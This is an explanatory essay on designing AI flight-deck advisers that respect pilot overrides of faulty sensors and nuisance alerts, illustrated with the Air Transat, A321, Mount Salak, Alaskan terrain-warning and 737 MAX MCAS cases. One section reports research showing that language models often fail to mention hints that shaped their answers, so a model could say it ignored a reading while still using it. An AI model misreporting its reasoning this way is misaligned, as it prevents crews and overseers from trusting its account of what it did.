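The pilots then noticed that the fuel on board was about 7 tonnes below the prediction. They checked the flight documents and engine readings for errors and found none. They began diverting to Lajes in the Azores. FAA's *Airbus A330-243* puts the start of the diversion at one hour and seven minutes after the leak began. Cabin crew looked at the wings and engines but saw no fuel in the dark. The pilots told investigators they believed the problem was a computer fault because they had no other signs of a fuel loss and no other ECAM warnings or cautions.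 They still believed this after the right engine stopped at 06:13. The left engine stopped 13 minutes later, and the captain glided the aircraft to Lajes. Everyone survived, though two people were seriously hurt in the evacuation.

GPIAA concluded that the aircraft would have reached Lajes with fuel remaining if the crew had followed the leak checklist when they recognised the loss at 05:53. The pilots had considered the checklist, but they doubted the readings, and the captain thought the checklist would require a descent that would reduce the aircraft's range.

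The crew treated the absence of a leak warning as evidence against a leak, although ECAM could not give one. No advisory AI was involved and the crew did not enter an override, but an adviser would create the same false reassurance if it dropped its leak check without telling the pilots. FlightGlobal's *Praise and blame from accident investigators for crew* reports that the investigators called for an automatic warning as soon as the figures for fuel used and fuel on board become inconsistent. Such a warning would depend on the tank sensors, so a crew who excluded those sensors would lose it.

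An earlier sign had appeared shortly after 05:00, when the crew noticed low oil temperature, low oil quantity and high oil pressure in the right engine, and doubted the readings. Investigators later traced them to the leak, which had sent an unusually large flow of fuel through the heat exchanger it shares with the oil. One leak therefore explained both anomalies, whereas separate indication faults would have required a coincidence. With the invented probabilities above, two independent sensor faults have a chance of 1 in 100 million, and a leak is 1,000 times as likely.

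When a crew excludes a second reading, an adviser should look for a single cause behind both. It can do this only if its designers know how the two readings are connected. The Air Transat crew found nothing in their manuals about the combination of oil readings they saw, and the airline's maintenance centre could not explain it.

### Frozen sensors on an Airbus A321

On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 crew spent almost an hour finding out which air data unit to switch off, according to an interim report by Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015). The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle of the oncoming air, and each fed its own air data unit. To prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift, the flight control computers lower the nose if this angle exceeds a limit. The crew had to remove a bad input in flight, which is the same problem pilots can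 face with an advisory system, although this protection moves the controls itself.

Sensors 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5 degrees during the climb from Bilbao. The limit falls as the aircraft flies faster, and it had dropped to 4.2 degrees by the time the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot. Because the frozen readings were above the limit, the computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute. The commander stopped the descent by pulling the sidestick fully back, then had to hold it more than halfway back to stay level.

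The computers were supposed to reject a faulty sensor by comparing all three and discarding any that strayed too far from the average. Because the two frozen sensors agreed, the computers discarded sensor 3, the only one that was working. The aircraft's fault display also pointed to sensor 3. The crew sent a text message to technicians on the ground, who suggested switching off unit 3 if necessary. The crew did so, but nothing changed.

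A dependency record would have made this predictable, because the computers had already stopped using unit 3 and none of their commands depended on it. The crew needed to know that the nose-down command depended on the readings from units 1 and 2. The technicians worked this out from the recorded angles and suggested that switching off unit 2 might be enough. When the crew tried it at 08:59, the computers changed to a mode without the stall protection. The nose-down command stopped and the autopilot worked again.

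This exclusion also led the computers to withdraw a protection. With unit 3 rejected and unit 2 off, they had only unit 1 left, whose sensor was also frozen, so they could no longer cross-check the angle that the protection relied on. The technicians had told the crew in advance that the mode would change. When an override leaves a function with too little independent evidence, an advisory system should likewise withdraw the function and say which one it has withdrawn, instead of continuing with whatever input is left.

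A month later, Airbus published a procedure for switching off two of the three units, and EASA made it mandatory through an emergency directive. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015) superseded that directive with one on replacing the sensors, and a rule on the US Department of Transportation website did the same for American operators. Airline crews generally have little freedom to experiment with aircraft systems in flight. Airbus allows them to reset a system in only three listed cases, one of which is when a procedure specifically tells them to. An advisory system can give pilots more freedom, because excluding one of its inputs does not change how the aircraft handles.

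### EASA's text on changing the system's picture

EASA comes close to asking for exclusion in its concept paper. Objective HF-03 calls for situation awareness shared by the user and the system. Under that objective, EASA says designers should enable the system to "modify its individual situation awareness on end user request". "Individual situation awareness" presumably means the system's representation of the situation. In the fuel case, the system would change its figure for fuel on board from 4,200 to 5,000 kg at the pilot's request.

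The text does not specify how to do this, so a designer could meet the wording by changing the number on the display while the alert logic kept using the old one. For complex and abnormal situations, HF-06 usefully adds that the system should be able to act on arguments from the user and recognise when it is working but relying on unreliable information. The second requirement applies to a fuel monitor with a faulty tank sensor, but EASA does not ask the system to list the dangers it can no longer detect.

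HF-03 also says that the shared picture should reflect the user's, which could be dangerous if the user is wrong. If an adviser had adopted the Air Transat crew's picture, it would have agreed that there was no leak. An adviser can use the pilot's figure in its calculations and still show what has been lost by the exclusion.

EASA wrote these objectives for collaborative systems at Level 2B, so they do not apply to a system that only informs or recommends. Issue 02 of the concept paper also covers only machine learning, whereas truth maintenance is a technique from symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit facts and rules. The proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to symbolic AI.

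### Removing an input from a learned model

A machine-learning model usually combines all its inputs using weights derived from examples, so it has no separate rule that the software can switch off. George Mason University's *Improved Aircraft Safety via Machine Learning-Generated Alert Rules* describes a patented alerting method in which a model trained on past flights uses data such as airspeed and pitch to calculate the probability that the aircraft's automation is in an erroneous configuration. If the pilot declares the airspeed unreliable, the software has no airspeed rule to delete, because airspeed may affect every result.

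A very simple model shows the difficulty. Suppose that training has produced this formula for the fuel on board:

fuel = 0.7 × tank reading + 0.3 × (departure fuel − fuel burned)

With the readings in the example, the result is 0.7 × 4,200 + 0.3 × 5,000 = 4,440 kg, which triggers the low-fuel alert. If the software replaces the excluded tank reading with zero, the result drops to 1,500 kg and the alert becomes more alarming. If it uses an average reading from past flights, say 6,000 kg, the result is 5,700 kg, which is higher than either instrument's reading. The correct result without the tank sensors is 5,000 kg. To get it, the software must raise the weight on the flow-meter figure from 0.3 to 1, because the original weights are right only when both inputs are used.

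Designers can train the model to handle missing values by blanking out inputs at random and adding a marker that shows which ones are absent. But pilots exclude readings when something looks wrong, not at random, so a model trained on blanks from ordinary flights may perform worse on the flights where pilots use the override.

Another method, marginalising, averages the model's output over the values that the missing input could have had. If t is the tank reading, r the remaining inputs and y the condition the model predicts, then

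P(y | r) = Σ P(y | r, t) × P(t | r)

where the sum runs over all possible tank readings. Each possible reading counts in proportion to its probability, given the other inputs. In the simple formula, the flow meters suggest a tank reading of about 5,000 kg, and the average result is the correct 5,000 kg. But the software learned what to expect in the tanks from past flights, almost all of them without leaks. Marginalising therefore assumes that there is no leak, and the pilot needs the same message about lost detection as before.

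The cleanest method is to use a separate model trained without the overridden input. The rejected reading cannot affect this model unless another input contains a copy of it, as the aircraft's weight might. *Handling Missing Values when Applying Classification Models* (Saar-Tsechansky and Provost, 2007) compared such reduced models with two ways of filling in missing values. The reduced models were consistently more accurate, sometimes by a wide margin. The study mainly used decision trees, which are much simpler than most modern networks.

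The drawback is the number of models the maker would have to test. An adviser with 20 inputs needs 20 extra models to cover the loss of any one input, and another 190 to cover the loss of any two. It is more practical to use learned models for narrow tasks, such as finding a runway in a camera image, and to enter each result in the dependency record. Ordinary rules can then combine the results, and the pilot can exclude one result without affecting the others. If a learned model loses an input and has no tested way of working without it, the system should withdraw that model's output.

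### Withdrawn facts in language models

A language model is harder still to control, because it generates each word from all the text so far. If the pilot says "ignore the tank reading", the software adds those words to the text but does not remove "4,200 kg" or any remarks the model has already based on it, such as a suggestion to divert. The instruction may change what the model writes next, but the reading can still affect the output.

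Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, found that language models do not reliably set aside old information. They gave models a stream of values in which later entries replaced earlier ones, then asked only for the latest. Although the correct answers appeared just before the question, the models' accuracy fell steadily towards zero as the number of replaced values grew, because they returned old values instead. Telling them to ignore the earlier entries helped only a little. The longest streams contained far more updates than a pilot would make to one fuel figure, so the test shows a weakness but does not give an error rate for the flight deck.

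An early mistake can also persist through a longer conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks either in one complete message or in pieces over several turns. Performance was 39 per cent lower on average when the information came in pieces. The models tended to make assumptions early, attempt an answer too soon and then rely on that attempt. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers put all the pieces into a single message.

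The model's own account of its reasoning cannot serve as a dependency record either. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. A model could therefore write that it has disregarded the tank reading while still giving advice that depends on it.

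Developers have since replaced the models in these three studies, and newer ones may be better at ignoring a rejected value. But a model could still use the value as long as it had access to it. A safer design keeps the facts in a database outside the language model and leaves the fuel calculation to ordinary software. When the pilot excludes the tank reading, the software starts a new text for the model, without the old reading or any earlier answer that relied on it. If the pilot later asks what the tank sensors showed, the software can retrieve the figure from the database and display it as excluded, without passing it to the model.

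## Limits on switching alerts off

A pilot who excludes a faulty tank sensor keeps the other fuel checks, but on many aircraft the only way to stop a troublesome alert is to switch off the whole function. Pilots have good reasons to want such a switch, because an alert that is nearly always wrong distracts them and they learn to ignore it. But crews have switched off working terrain warnings and then flown into mountains. The evidence for and against such switches comes from conventional alerting systems and laboratory experiments, not from AI advisers.

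### Why most alerts about a rare danger are false

Suppose that one approach in 10,000 is heading for the ground. A terrain warning system detects 99 per cent of these approaches and raises a false alert on 1 per cent of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alert is true is

P(danger | alert) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) = 0.0098

or about 1 in 100. A pilot who flies 500 approaches a year would hear five false alerts a year and one true alert in about 20 years.

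Better detection would hardly change this. Even if the system caught every dangerous approach, 99 in 100 alerts would still be false. For half the alerts to be true, the false-alert rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 1 in 10,000.

A 1 per cent chance of hitting the ground is still serious, since the alert has raised the probability 98-fold. If a crash costs L and an unneeded go-around costs C, ignoring the alert makes sense only if 0.0098 × L is less than C, that is, if a crash costs less than about 102 go-arounds. No airline would accept that valuation, so the pilot should respond to every alert unless they have other evidence, such as a clear view of the ground. Pilots want to switch such a system off because most of its alerts are false, but that alone does not justify doing so. The argument for a switch has to rest on how repeated false alerts affect the crew.

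### How people respond to unreliable alerts

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warns in an advisory circular, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), that frequent false and nuisance alerts add to the crew's workload and lower their confidence in the system. The crew may then ignore a real alert.

Psychologists distinguish compliance, acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, assuming all is well when no alert sounds. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had people perform a tracking task while an automated aid monitored for system failures. The aid's misses reduced reliance, while its false alerts reduced both compliance and reliance.

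In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled the results of 20 studies and estimated that people do worse with an aid than without one if its reliability is below about 70 per cent. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) put the threshold at around 75 per cent in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*. They add that people may continue to depend on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it. People also depend on very reliable aids less than they should.

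Neither threshold can serve as a standard for a terrain warning, because reliability in this sense counts correct silences as well as correct alerts. Wickens and Colcombe also express their threshold as a sensitivity of 1.35, using the measure

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alert rate)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations. An aid that detects 75 per cent of faults and raises false alerts on 25 per cent of normal cases has this sensitivity. If half the cases contain a fault, three-quarters of its alerts are true. The terrain system in the example has a sensitivity of 4.65 and is right on 99 per cent of approaches, so it is far above the threshold on both measures. Yet 99 per cent of its alerts are false, because the danger is so rare. A maker who quotes only overall reliability therefore leaves out the number that pilots experience.

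False alerts do not always cause people to neglect true ones. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts that warned US controllers of aircraft coming too close together. About 45 per cent were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they neglected true ones or responded late. Many had acted before the alert. They could see the traffic on radar and judge each alert for themselves. A pilot in cloud cannot check a terrain warning by looking outside.

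An alert can also do harm while it sounds. The stick shaker vibrates the control column loudly to warn of a stall. In both fatal 737 MAX accidents, in 2018 and 2019, a faulty sensor set it off when the aircraft was not stalling. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) reports the Canadian regulator's view that constant noise and vibration affect pilots' ability to continue flying safely. Pilots in this situation need a way to stop the warning, even if they would still heed the next one.

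### Mount Salak, 2012

On 9 May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet 100 on a demonstration flight struck Mount Salak, a 7,200-foot volcano in Indonesia, killing all 45 people on board. The crew had approval to descend to 6,000 feet and fly a right-hand orbit. FlightGlobal, citing the official findings, reports that a long conversation unrelated to the flight distracted the crew, and the captain, who was flying, did not keep turning. According to Claims Journal (2012), he was chatting with a potential buyer.

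The terrain warning system first sounded 38 seconds before impact, announcing terrain ahead and then giving six "avoid terrain" warnings. The captain assumed that the terrain database was faulty and then switched the system off. The system was working, and Business Recorder quotes the head of the investigation as saying that recovery action could have avoided the crash.

*Circle of Confusion* (Lacagnina, 2013) lists the crew's unfamiliarity with the nearby mountains among the factors in the accident. The captain therefore had little knowledge of his own to check the warnings against. The investigators also cited the lack of a minimum safe altitude warning for air traffic controllers. Such a warning would have given the crew information independent of the equipment the captain distrusted.

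### Ketchikan, 2015, and Togiak, 2016

Pilots in Alaska inhibited terrain warnings because of nuisance alerts, not because they suspected faults. Their equipment raised alerts below 700 feet above the ground, but they could legally fly as low as 500 feet. Informa Markets' *Technical improvements are being developed for low-altitude, low-visibility flight* reports that pilots complained of continuous alerts at these heights and kept the system inhibited most of the time.

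In 2015, a Promech Air turbine Otter hit a mountainside near Ketchikan during a sightseeing flight in marginal weather, killing the pilot and eight cruise passengers. The cockpit display could have given the pilot visual and audible warnings that he was too close to the ground, but he had inhibited them. Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* says investigators found the display's toggle switch set to "Inhibit", and AVweb's *TAWS Turned Off Before Crash* describes inhibiting terrain warnings as common practice in mountainous terrain.

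The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the pilot's decision to continue visual flight into instrument conditions, and a company culture that tacitly endorsed flying in hazardous weather. Its probable cause did not mention the switch, but the board did treat nuisance alerts as a safety issue. In recommendation A-17-35, it asked the FAA to find ways of giving single-engine aeroplanes at low altitude effective terrain warnings with fewer nuisance alerts. According to Informa Markets, the FAA passed the problem to the General Aviation Joint Steering Committee, a group of government and industry representatives.

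While the board was still investigating, another fatal accident involved the same practice. On 2 October 2016, a Cessna Caravan operated by Hageland Aviation Services as Ravn Connect flight 3153 hit a mountain about 10 nautical miles from Togiak, killing the two pilots and their passenger. NTSB's *Crash of Ravn Connect Flight 3153* reports that the plane was flying under visual flight rules, probably in instrument conditions. The board concluded that the terrain alerts were probably off for most or all of the flight.

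In a simulation of the flight, the equipment gave nearly continuous alerts. Leaving the system on might therefore not have saved the aircraft, because the crew would have had to pick out the alert about the mountain from all the alerts about ground they were clearing safely. The problem began with an alert threshold that did not suit the operation.

The switch made matters worse because it had no time limit. In *Hageland Aviation Cessna 208B Grand Caravan*, a 2018 presentation, the NTSB notes that the alerts stay off until the pilot turns them back on, so pilots may unintentionally fly for long periods without protection. Hageland allowed routine use of the switch and gave inadequate guidance on turning the alerts back on, both of which Flight Safety Foundation lists as contributing factors. The NTSB recommended that the FAA change the equipment standard so that manually silenced alerts do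 not stay off indefinitely. It also asked the FAA to improve voluntary training in avoiding terrain because, according to AVweb's *NTSB Cites Inadequate Training In Fatal Crash*, only helicopter operators in this class had to provide an approved programme.

The practice continued after these recommendations. In July 2018, three months after the Togiak report, a Taquan Air floatplane crashed near Ketchikan with its terrain warnings off. All 11 people on board survived. Anchorage Daily News' *Terrain warning system in floatplane that crashed near Ketchikan was turned off* (2018) reports that Taquan had bought Promech's operations in 2016. Aviation Week lists three more Alaskan crashes with inhibited terrain warnings, at Aleknagik in 2010, Saint Mary's in 2013 and Juneau soon after the Promech accident.

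Six such crashes in eight years show that the practice was widespread, but not how much danger it added. If pilots kept the system off on nine flights in ten, about nine crashes in ten would happen with it off even if the alerts made no difference. A better measure would compare crash rates with the system on and off, in similar weather and terrain. Flight data recorders could supply the number of flights in each group if they stored the switch position.

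### What the certification rule allows

For large aeroplanes, 14 CFR 25.1322(d) requires designers to prevent false and nuisance alerts that are "inappropriate or unnecessary" (FAA, 2022). Designers must also give the crew a way to suppress the attention-getting part of an alert when a failure of the alerting function has caused it and it interferes with the crew's ability to fly the aircraft safely.

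The rule calls for suppressing the attention-getting part of an alert (the sound, flashing light or vibration) rather than excluding the alert. Paragraph (c) separately lets the crew acknowledge and silence each occurrence of an ordinary warning or caution, unless the rules require its cues to be continuous. Paragraph (d) covers a false warning that won't stop.

The control for silencing alerts must not be so readily available that a pilot could operate it inadvertently or "by habitual reflexive action". A pilot who has silenced 99 false alerts with the same easy movement may silence the hundredth, a true one, before working out what it means. A guarded switch, or one that the pilot has to pull, interrupts that habit. But the control must still be within reach of a pilot who is struggling with the aircraft. FAA guidance in DOT (2013) therefore lists both the logic for inhibiting and suppressing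 alerts and the accessibility of the controls among the things to evaluate.

After a pilot suppresses an alert, the system must show clearly and unmistakably that the alert is off. Without that indication, the crew could take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong, as the Air Transat crew did.

The FAA adopted these provisions in a final rule, also called *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), which harmonised its standard with EASA's CS 25.1322. The rule took effect on 3 January 2011 and applies to designs submitted after that date and to some changes to older ones. The standard is for large transport aeroplanes, so it did not cover the Otter or the Caravan.

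The Alaskan accidents show why the rule treats the two kinds of unwanted alert differently. The equipment there had not failed, so a designer following paragraph (d) would have had to reduce the nuisance alerts instead of relying on a switch. At Mount Salak, the captain believed that the equipment had failed, but paragraph (d) does not require the system to test such a belief before it accepts the pilot's command.

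### The 737 MAX law

The US Congress has required the Boeing 737 MAX family to have a means of turning off particular alerts. A 2020 law would have barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after 27 December 2022 unless they had a modern crew alerting system. The 737-7 and 737-10 were going to miss that deadline. In December 2022, Congress waived the requirement for designs already submitted to the FAA, but attached conditions to the whole MAX family.

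Section 44744 of *Title 49* of the U.S. Code sets out those conditions. Each MAX needs an improved angle-of-attack system and a way to turn off the stall and overspeed warnings, or equivalents that the FAA accepts. Boeing must pay for the changes. The law does not limit the shutoff to erroneous alerts, although Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* describes it as a switch for silencing nuisance warnings.

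The deadlines are counted from the FAA's certification of the 737-10 on 20 October 2026, reported in Khaleej Times' *US regulator certifies Boeing's 737 MAX 10, clearing way for deliveries* (2026). From October 2027, every newly built MAX must have both features to receive an FAA airworthiness certificate, and airlines must have modified their existing aircraft by October 2029, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. The modification includes a new cockpit panel. In a December 2025 notice, *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, the FAA told operators to expect installation instructions for the panel once the 737-10 was certified.

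Boeing's design automatically excludes faulty angle-of-attack data, which also suppresses the false stall warning by removing its cause. Five software monitors check whether each of the two angle-of-attack vanes on the nose moves as it should. At take-off, for example, a vane should briefly rotate to a high value, then settle near zero as the aircraft gains speed. If a vane does not move as expected, the software blocks its data from other systems or replaces it with a default value, and the pilots see an "AOA FAIL" message that identifies the left or right vane.

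The switch is the backup for faults that get past the monitors. The pilot can pull it to stop the shaking and then work through the checklist. Pulling it doesn't correct the data, and a shaker that is off cannot warn of a real stall.

Boeing says its engineers searched several million flight records and that the monitors would have caught every vane failure they found. Boeing ran this test itself, using past failures, so it does not show how the monitors would handle a new kind of failure. Boeing also does not say how often the monitors would reject a healthy vane. Checking each sensor against its expected behaviour is still a sound principle, because it avoids the problem on the Airbus A321, where two frozen sensors outvoted the working one.

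### Four limits and how they would have worked

An advisory system could use at least four methods to limit what a pilot can switch off. Each works for only some of these cases.

| Limit | Mount Salak | Ketchikan and Togiak | False stall warning on a 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot can silence the alert but not exclude it | Keeps the mountain on the display, though the captain had already dismissed it | Pilots would have to silence alerts again and again | Stops the shaking so that the crew can work |
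| The override expires after a set time | Too slow, with 38 seconds from first alert to impact | Restores forgotten warnings, but brings back the nuisance alerts | Could restart the shaking while the vane is still faulty |
| The override applies only in one place or flight phase | Prevents it, if the airline has not approved the area in advance | Works when the pilot leaves the area, but not if cloud forms inside it | Little use, because the fault travels with the aircraft |
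| The display always shows what is off | Little use, because the captain knew | Reminds the crew, who may stop noticing a message they see on every flight | Tells the crew that they have lost a stall warning |

The best limit depends on why the pilot wants to switch the alert off. If a faulty sensor is causing the alert, the override should last until landing or until the pilot withdraws it, because the sensor would still be faulty when a timer ran out. If the system has an independent source to replace the sensor, it should exclude the sensor. If not, the pilot should be able to silence the alert, and the display should show which protection is missing.

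A pilot's claim that the equipment is faulty can sometimes be tested in seconds. The Mount Salak captain, for example, blamed the terrain database. An adviser could check the database using the radio altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height above the ground directly. Subtracting that height from the aircraft's altitude gives the elevation of the ground below. If this elevation had matched the database for the past minute, the adviser could display "Terrain data matches radio height" before accepting the override. The match would not prove that the database was right about the ground ahead, but it would count against the captain's explanation. The warning should continue during the check.

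Lowering the height at which a nuisance alert sounds is safer than switching the alert off. If an Alaskan operator lowers the alert height from 700 to 400 feet, a pilot flying level at the legal 500 feet gets no alert over flat ground but still gets one when the ground rises. The lower setting does reduce warning time. At 150 knots, towards a slope that rises one foot for every five feet of distance, an aircraft covers the last 400 feet of clearance in about 8 seconds, compared with 14 seconds for 700 feet. A system that looks ahead along the flight path can warn earlier than one that relies on height alone. The operator and the manufacturer should choose the lower setting before the flight, because a pilot in the air cannot easily work out how much warning time would be lost.

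Expiry also works better when it depends on the aircraft's situation rather than on elapsed time. The Togiak aircraft crashed about 24 minutes after departure. A ten-minute inhibition would have expired twice in that time, and if the aircraft was still low, the alerts would have restarted at once. The pilots would soon have learned to renew the inhibition by reflex. Instead, the system could restore the normal setting whenever the aircraft has been above 700 feet for a minute. Nuisance alerts don't occur above that height, so the pilot would lose nothing, and each new descent would start with the warnings on.

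A limit tied to place needs a similar condition for weather. Promech's pilots knew their routes, and it may be reasonable to let pilots switch off alerts over familiar terrain while they can see it. The alerts should come back on when visibility falls, because the pilot can no longer rely on seeing the ground. The system would need a camera or a current weather report to detect this, and reports are sparse in remote areas. Without either, it could prompt the pilot to confirm that the ground is in sight each time the aircraft enters a new valley. Those prompts add work, so the lower alert height is probably the better choice for a single pilot.

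The display has to stay noticeable even when pilots use an override on every flight. A small "terrain off" label can remain on the screen, but it should change when the risk changes, for instance by moving next to the flight path when the stored map shows higher ground ahead. The system must therefore keep calculating the hazard after the pilot silences the alert, so the switch cannot cut off the whole function.

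## Working on after an override

A system still has most of its work to do after an override. It should accept the decision and help the crew carry it out safely. In the fuel case, the pilot has excluded the tank reading of 4,200 kg and declined a diversion. The system now plans with the 5,000 kg shown by the flow meters, and the flight needs 4,600 kg. If the system shut down, the crew would lose its help for the rest of the flight because of one disputed sensor. If it kept recommending the diversion, they would soon dismiss its messages unread.

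### Replanning around the pilot's choice

Planning software searches the courses of action open to the aircraft, discards those that break a constraint, such as a minimum runway length, and ranks the rest. The pilot's decision becomes one more constraint:

best plan = the plan a with the highest V(a) that satisfies C₁(a), …, Cₙ(a) and P(a)

where V measures how well a plan serves the flight, the Cs are the ordinary constraints and P is the pilot's. A constraint is firmer than a low score. If the software only marked the diversion down, it would come back to the top of the list as soon as the other plans got slightly worse.

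The system also has to check the pilot's plan against new events. Say a controller asks the crew to hold for 15 minutes near the destination, and the aircraft burns 40 kg a minute while holding. The flight has 400 kg to spare by the pilot's own figure, enough for only 10 minutes of holding. The system should report the shortfall at once and offer the remaining options, such as slowing down now to absorb part of the delay or landing elsewhere.

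The pilot has already declined to land elsewhere, but the new reason for doing so does not depend on the tank reading. If the override covered only diversions based on the tank sensors, the system may suggest landing elsewhere. If it covered all diversions, the system should report that a 15-minute hold leaves the flight 200 kg short and ask whether the restriction still stands. When no plan satisfies every constraint, the system should show which ones conflict. It should never drop the pilot's constraint without telling anyone.

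EASA describes much of this under objective HF-05. The system monitors what the user does in a complex situation, predicts the results, and offers alternatives if its own solution differs. It describes outcomes in operational terms such as time, workload and route miles, so the crew can compare a proposal with their own plan.

The crew also needs to know what the system can no longer do. Under HF-06, EASA says that users who lose a service are in a "degraded mode" and will not be aware of all the consequences, so the system should explain them. In the fuel case, the reminder that leak detection is lost could also show that diversion planning still works. EASA also accepts that withdrawing the whole service is sometimes right. This applies when too few inputs remain to support any useful output, which is rarely the case after excluding one sensor.

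### MCAS and the pilot's trim switch

The best-documented failure to respect an override involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX. MCAS followed a fixed rule and moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without the pilot's approval, so it was neither AI nor advisory. But its bad rule for what to do after a pilot's correction is still relevant to advisory AI, because any system that continues after a correction needs such a rule.

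FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) explains that certification rules require the control column to become harder to pull as the angle of attack increases. On the MAX, MCAS provides the extra force by trimming the nose down when the angle is high, the flaps are up and the pilot is flying by hand. In normal flight, the angle should never be high enough to activate MCAS.

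A pilot could oppose MCAS by using the electric trim switch to move the stabiliser the other way. According to the FAA's review of the aircraft (2020), releasing that switch reset MCAS, which trimmed nose-down again five seconds after the release if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its current position, so the movements added up if the pilot did not fully reverse them.

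Boeing had also removed a more instinctive override. According to an international panel of regulators quoted in Satcom Guru's blog post *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), pilots of every earlier Boeing could stop an uncommanded stabiliser movement just by moving the column, but with a malfunctioning MCAS they also had to use the electric trim within the same three seconds.

On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed on 29 October 2018 and killed all 189 people on board, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The flight recorder shows that MCAS trimmed nose-down more than 20 times in the last six and a half minutes. The captain countered nearly every command and kept the trim close to where he needed it. He then handed control to the first officer, who used shorter trim inputs. Over the next 47 seconds, MCAS trimmed down for about 23 seconds and the first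 officer trimmed up for about eight. The stabiliser setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3, and the first officer could not hold the nose up even by pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They stopped the repeated commands with the cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim. The only override that lasted therefore disabled a whole function, and the pilots had to work out for themselves that they needed it, because neither their manual nor their training mentioned MCAS.

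Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the left angle-of-attack value became erroneous 10 seconds after the aircraft rotated for take-off. The crew found it increasingly difficult, and finally impossible, to oppose MCAS with the column and the electric trim while the engines were still at take-off thrust.

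Investigators disagreed about how much of this to blame on the design. Flightradar24 reports that the Ethiopian investigators named MCAS alone as the probable cause, and that their American and French counterparts published separate comments, a highly unusual step. Those comments put more weight on the crew's handling of the emergency. Even on that view, a design that makes pilots repeat the same correction every few seconds uses up the attention they need to find the fault.

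### What the redesign changed

The FAA's directive required new flight control software before the MAX could return to service. The table combines the directive with the agency's review.

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One angle-of-attack sensor could activate it | Both sensors must support activation |
| After the pilot trims and releases the switch | Another nose-down command after five seconds, if the reading was still high | No further command until the angle has returned to a low value and risen again |
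| Size of the movement | A fixed step each time, with no limit on the total | Limited so that the pilot can control pitch with the column alone |
| If the sensors disagree | It kept using the faulty one | The software switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time |
| What the crew sees | A disagreement message only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge | A disagreement message on every aircraft, and a "SPEED TRIM FAIL" light when MCAS is off |

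The 21-degree difference on the Lion Air aircraft was nearly four times the new limit, so the redesigned software would have switched MCAS off. The change to the reset rule matters just as much for an advisory system. The pilot's correction originally allowed MCAS to act again, but now only a change in the measured angle does.

The redesign also disables MCAS when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, because the software cannot tell which one is wrong. Bereaved families and the British Airline Pilots Association, among others, argued for at least three sources of angle-of-attack data. The FAA replied that the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS, so the system need not remain available after a failure. A third sensor would not necessarily reveal which one is wrong, as the frozen sensors on the Airbus A321 showed.

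The FAA's argument works because the aircraft can do without MCAS. It applies less well to an adviser that warns of terrain or fuel leaks, because switching the adviser off removes a protection the crew may need on the same flight. For such a system, it is better to exclude only the doubtful input.

*Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, an unsigned commentary on the US Senate Commerce Committee's website, goes further than the FAA and argues that the first design broke existing rules. Under those rules, a probable malfunction may have only minor effects on the controls. If that is right, the rules were adequate and the fault lay in how Boeing and the FAA applied them.

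### When the system may raise the matter again

An advisory system needs a re-raise condition, its own version of the new MCAS reset rule. This condition defines what new evidence justifies raising an overridden matter again. Neither the passing of time nor the system's continued disagreement with the pilot is enough.

In the fuel case, the gap between the two fuel figures was 800 kg when the pilot excluded the tank reading, and the odds of a leak against a sensor fault were 1 to 10. Twenty minutes later the gap is 1,100 kg. A sensor with a fixed error would show a constant gap, while a leak makes the gap grow. Some faulty sensors drift, however, so growth does not prove a leak. Assume that 80 per cent of leaks would produce this much growth and that 4 per cent of faulty sensors would. The growth is then 20 times likelier with a leak, and Bayes' rule gives

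new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = (1/10) × (0.80/0.04) = 2

Odds of 2 to 1 in favour of a leak mean a probability of about 67 per cent. The pilot's explanation was ten times as likely as a leak when the pilot chose it, but new evidence has made it half as likely as a leak. The earlier decision was still reasonable on the evidence available at the time.

The larger gap comes from the sensors that the pilot excluded, so a strict exclusion would prevent the system from using it. A sensible exception is to let a separate monitor track how the excluded reading changes. The monitor may only issue a message about the override itself, and the reading stays out of the fuel prediction and the diversion planning. The system should announce this exception when it reads the override back: "Tank reading excluded. Gap still monitored." A pilot who knows that the sensor is drifting can then switch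 the monitor off too. The system can use evidence from other equipment, such as the odd oil readings on the Air Transat flight, without an exception.

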